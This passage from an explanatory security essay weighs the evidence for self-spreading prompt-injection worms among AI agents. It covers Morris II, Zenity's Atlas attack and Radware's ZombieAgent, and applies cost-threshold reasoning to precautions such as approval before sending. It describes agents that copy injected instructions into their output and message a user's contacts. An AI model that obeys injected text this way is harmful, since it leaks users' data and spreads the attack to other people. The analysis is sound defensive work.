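| It copies the instructions into its own output | Morris II | Demonstrated |
| It sends messages to the user's contacts | Zenity's attack on Atlas | Demonstrated |
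| The recipients' agents follow the copy | Morris II, in the laboratory | Feasible |
| Enough of them do so for the attack to grow | No test in a real network | Gap |
| The users notice nothing | No study of this attack | Gap |
| Whole chain between users of commercial products | Laboratory prototypes | Feasible |

ATLAS rates the technique higher, as demonstrated, with Morris II as its only case, according to the entry copied in PromptRiskDB's *LLM Prompt Self-Replication*. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because MITRE's *LLM Prompt Self-Replication* defines the technique as making a model repeat the injected prompt in its output so that it can reach other models. For the worst case, the copies must also get past other companies' filters, reach agents with permission to send, and work on models that the attacker never tested.

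Of the attacks shown on live products, Radware's ZombieAgent comes closest to one that agents spread themselves, but the attacker's server sent the new messages. A provider could stop it by blocking that server, whereas there would be no single server to block if the agents sent the copies.

A low chance that an attack spreads along any one line of agents doesn't mean an outbreak is unlikely. If each agent in a line of five is compromised half the time, there is about a 3% chance that all five are compromised. But if each agent writes to 20 new ones, there are 3.2 million such lines, and on average about 100,000 of them would be fully compromised. Real contacts overlap and many have no agent, so the true number would be far smaller.

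There appears to be no public report of such an outbreak among ordinary users' agents. The rule of three is especially weak here because it assumes independent trials, and connected agents can spread an attack to each other. A million sessions without an outbreak would not rule out a first one tomorrow that reached thousands of mailboxes. The number of agents that read strangers' messages and can reply without approval may also be growing, in which case last year's record came from a safer network than today's.

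### Waiting for real attacks or preparing for all of them

A security team could act on an attack only after real attackers have used it. This policy has a sensible basis, because teams have more flaws than they have time to fix, and attackers use only some of them. An undated copy of CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* has 1,371 entries, few enough for a large organization to manage. ATT&CK's rule similarly keeps defenders from spending time on methods that no attacker uses.

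This policy is weak because evidence of real use may come too late. In the Cline case, the trace of an earlier attempt was in a deleted issue, so a company waiting for proof of a real attack would have had no warning before the altered package appeared. Silent copying could stay rated "demonstrated" for years after the first theft if no victim notices.

The opposite policy is to treat every feasible attack as imminent. This happens in CVSS if a customer never replaces the default value for exploit maturity. Every flaw then counts as attacked, so the metric no longer helps to decide which one to fix first. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* encourages users to look beyond the base score for this reason. With agents, excessive caution also uses up people's attention. If the shopkeeper required approval for everything, she would face many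 more prompts, and the user studies found that people approve many harmful requests even when asked.

A better choice takes into account how much harm an attack would do and whether anyone could undo it. If a precaution costs *C* a year and would prevent a loss *L*, it pays for itself when the yearly probability of the loss exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose a precaution costs the shopkeeper $20 a year in lost time (all figures are invented). If it stops an agent from deleting a folder that she could restore from a backup for $100, it is worthwhile only if the chance of that deletion in a year is above 20%. If it stops the agent from leaking her customer list, at a loss of $50,000, the threshold is 0.04%. She couldn't undo the leak, because the attacker would already have read the list.

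This also determines how much evidence of safety she needs. About 14 years of use without a leak by comparable users, such as 14 users for a year each, would show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 20%. Showing that it is below 0.04% would take about 7,500 such years, provided that any leak would have been detected. The absence of known cases will therefore rarely justify skipping an easy precaution against severe and irreversible harm.

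How much evidence to wait for also depends on how easily the precaution can be reversed. The shopkeeper can disconnect a payment account and reconnect it later if the evidence improves. A firm can't recover the money it spends rebuilding all its systems around a threat that never materializes, so it has more reason to wait for a test of the whole chain.

Attacks on the mailbox have been demonstrated and the loss would be irreversible, which is enough to justify closing the agent's outward channels now or keeping the most sensitive mail away from it. The evidence for spread between agents is weaker, but requiring approval before an agent sends anything takes little effort and also blocks some other attacks. A special defence against worms would be hard to justify for one shop. The assistant's vendor has a stronger case for building one, because an outbreak could reach many of its customers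 before anyone had time to assess it.
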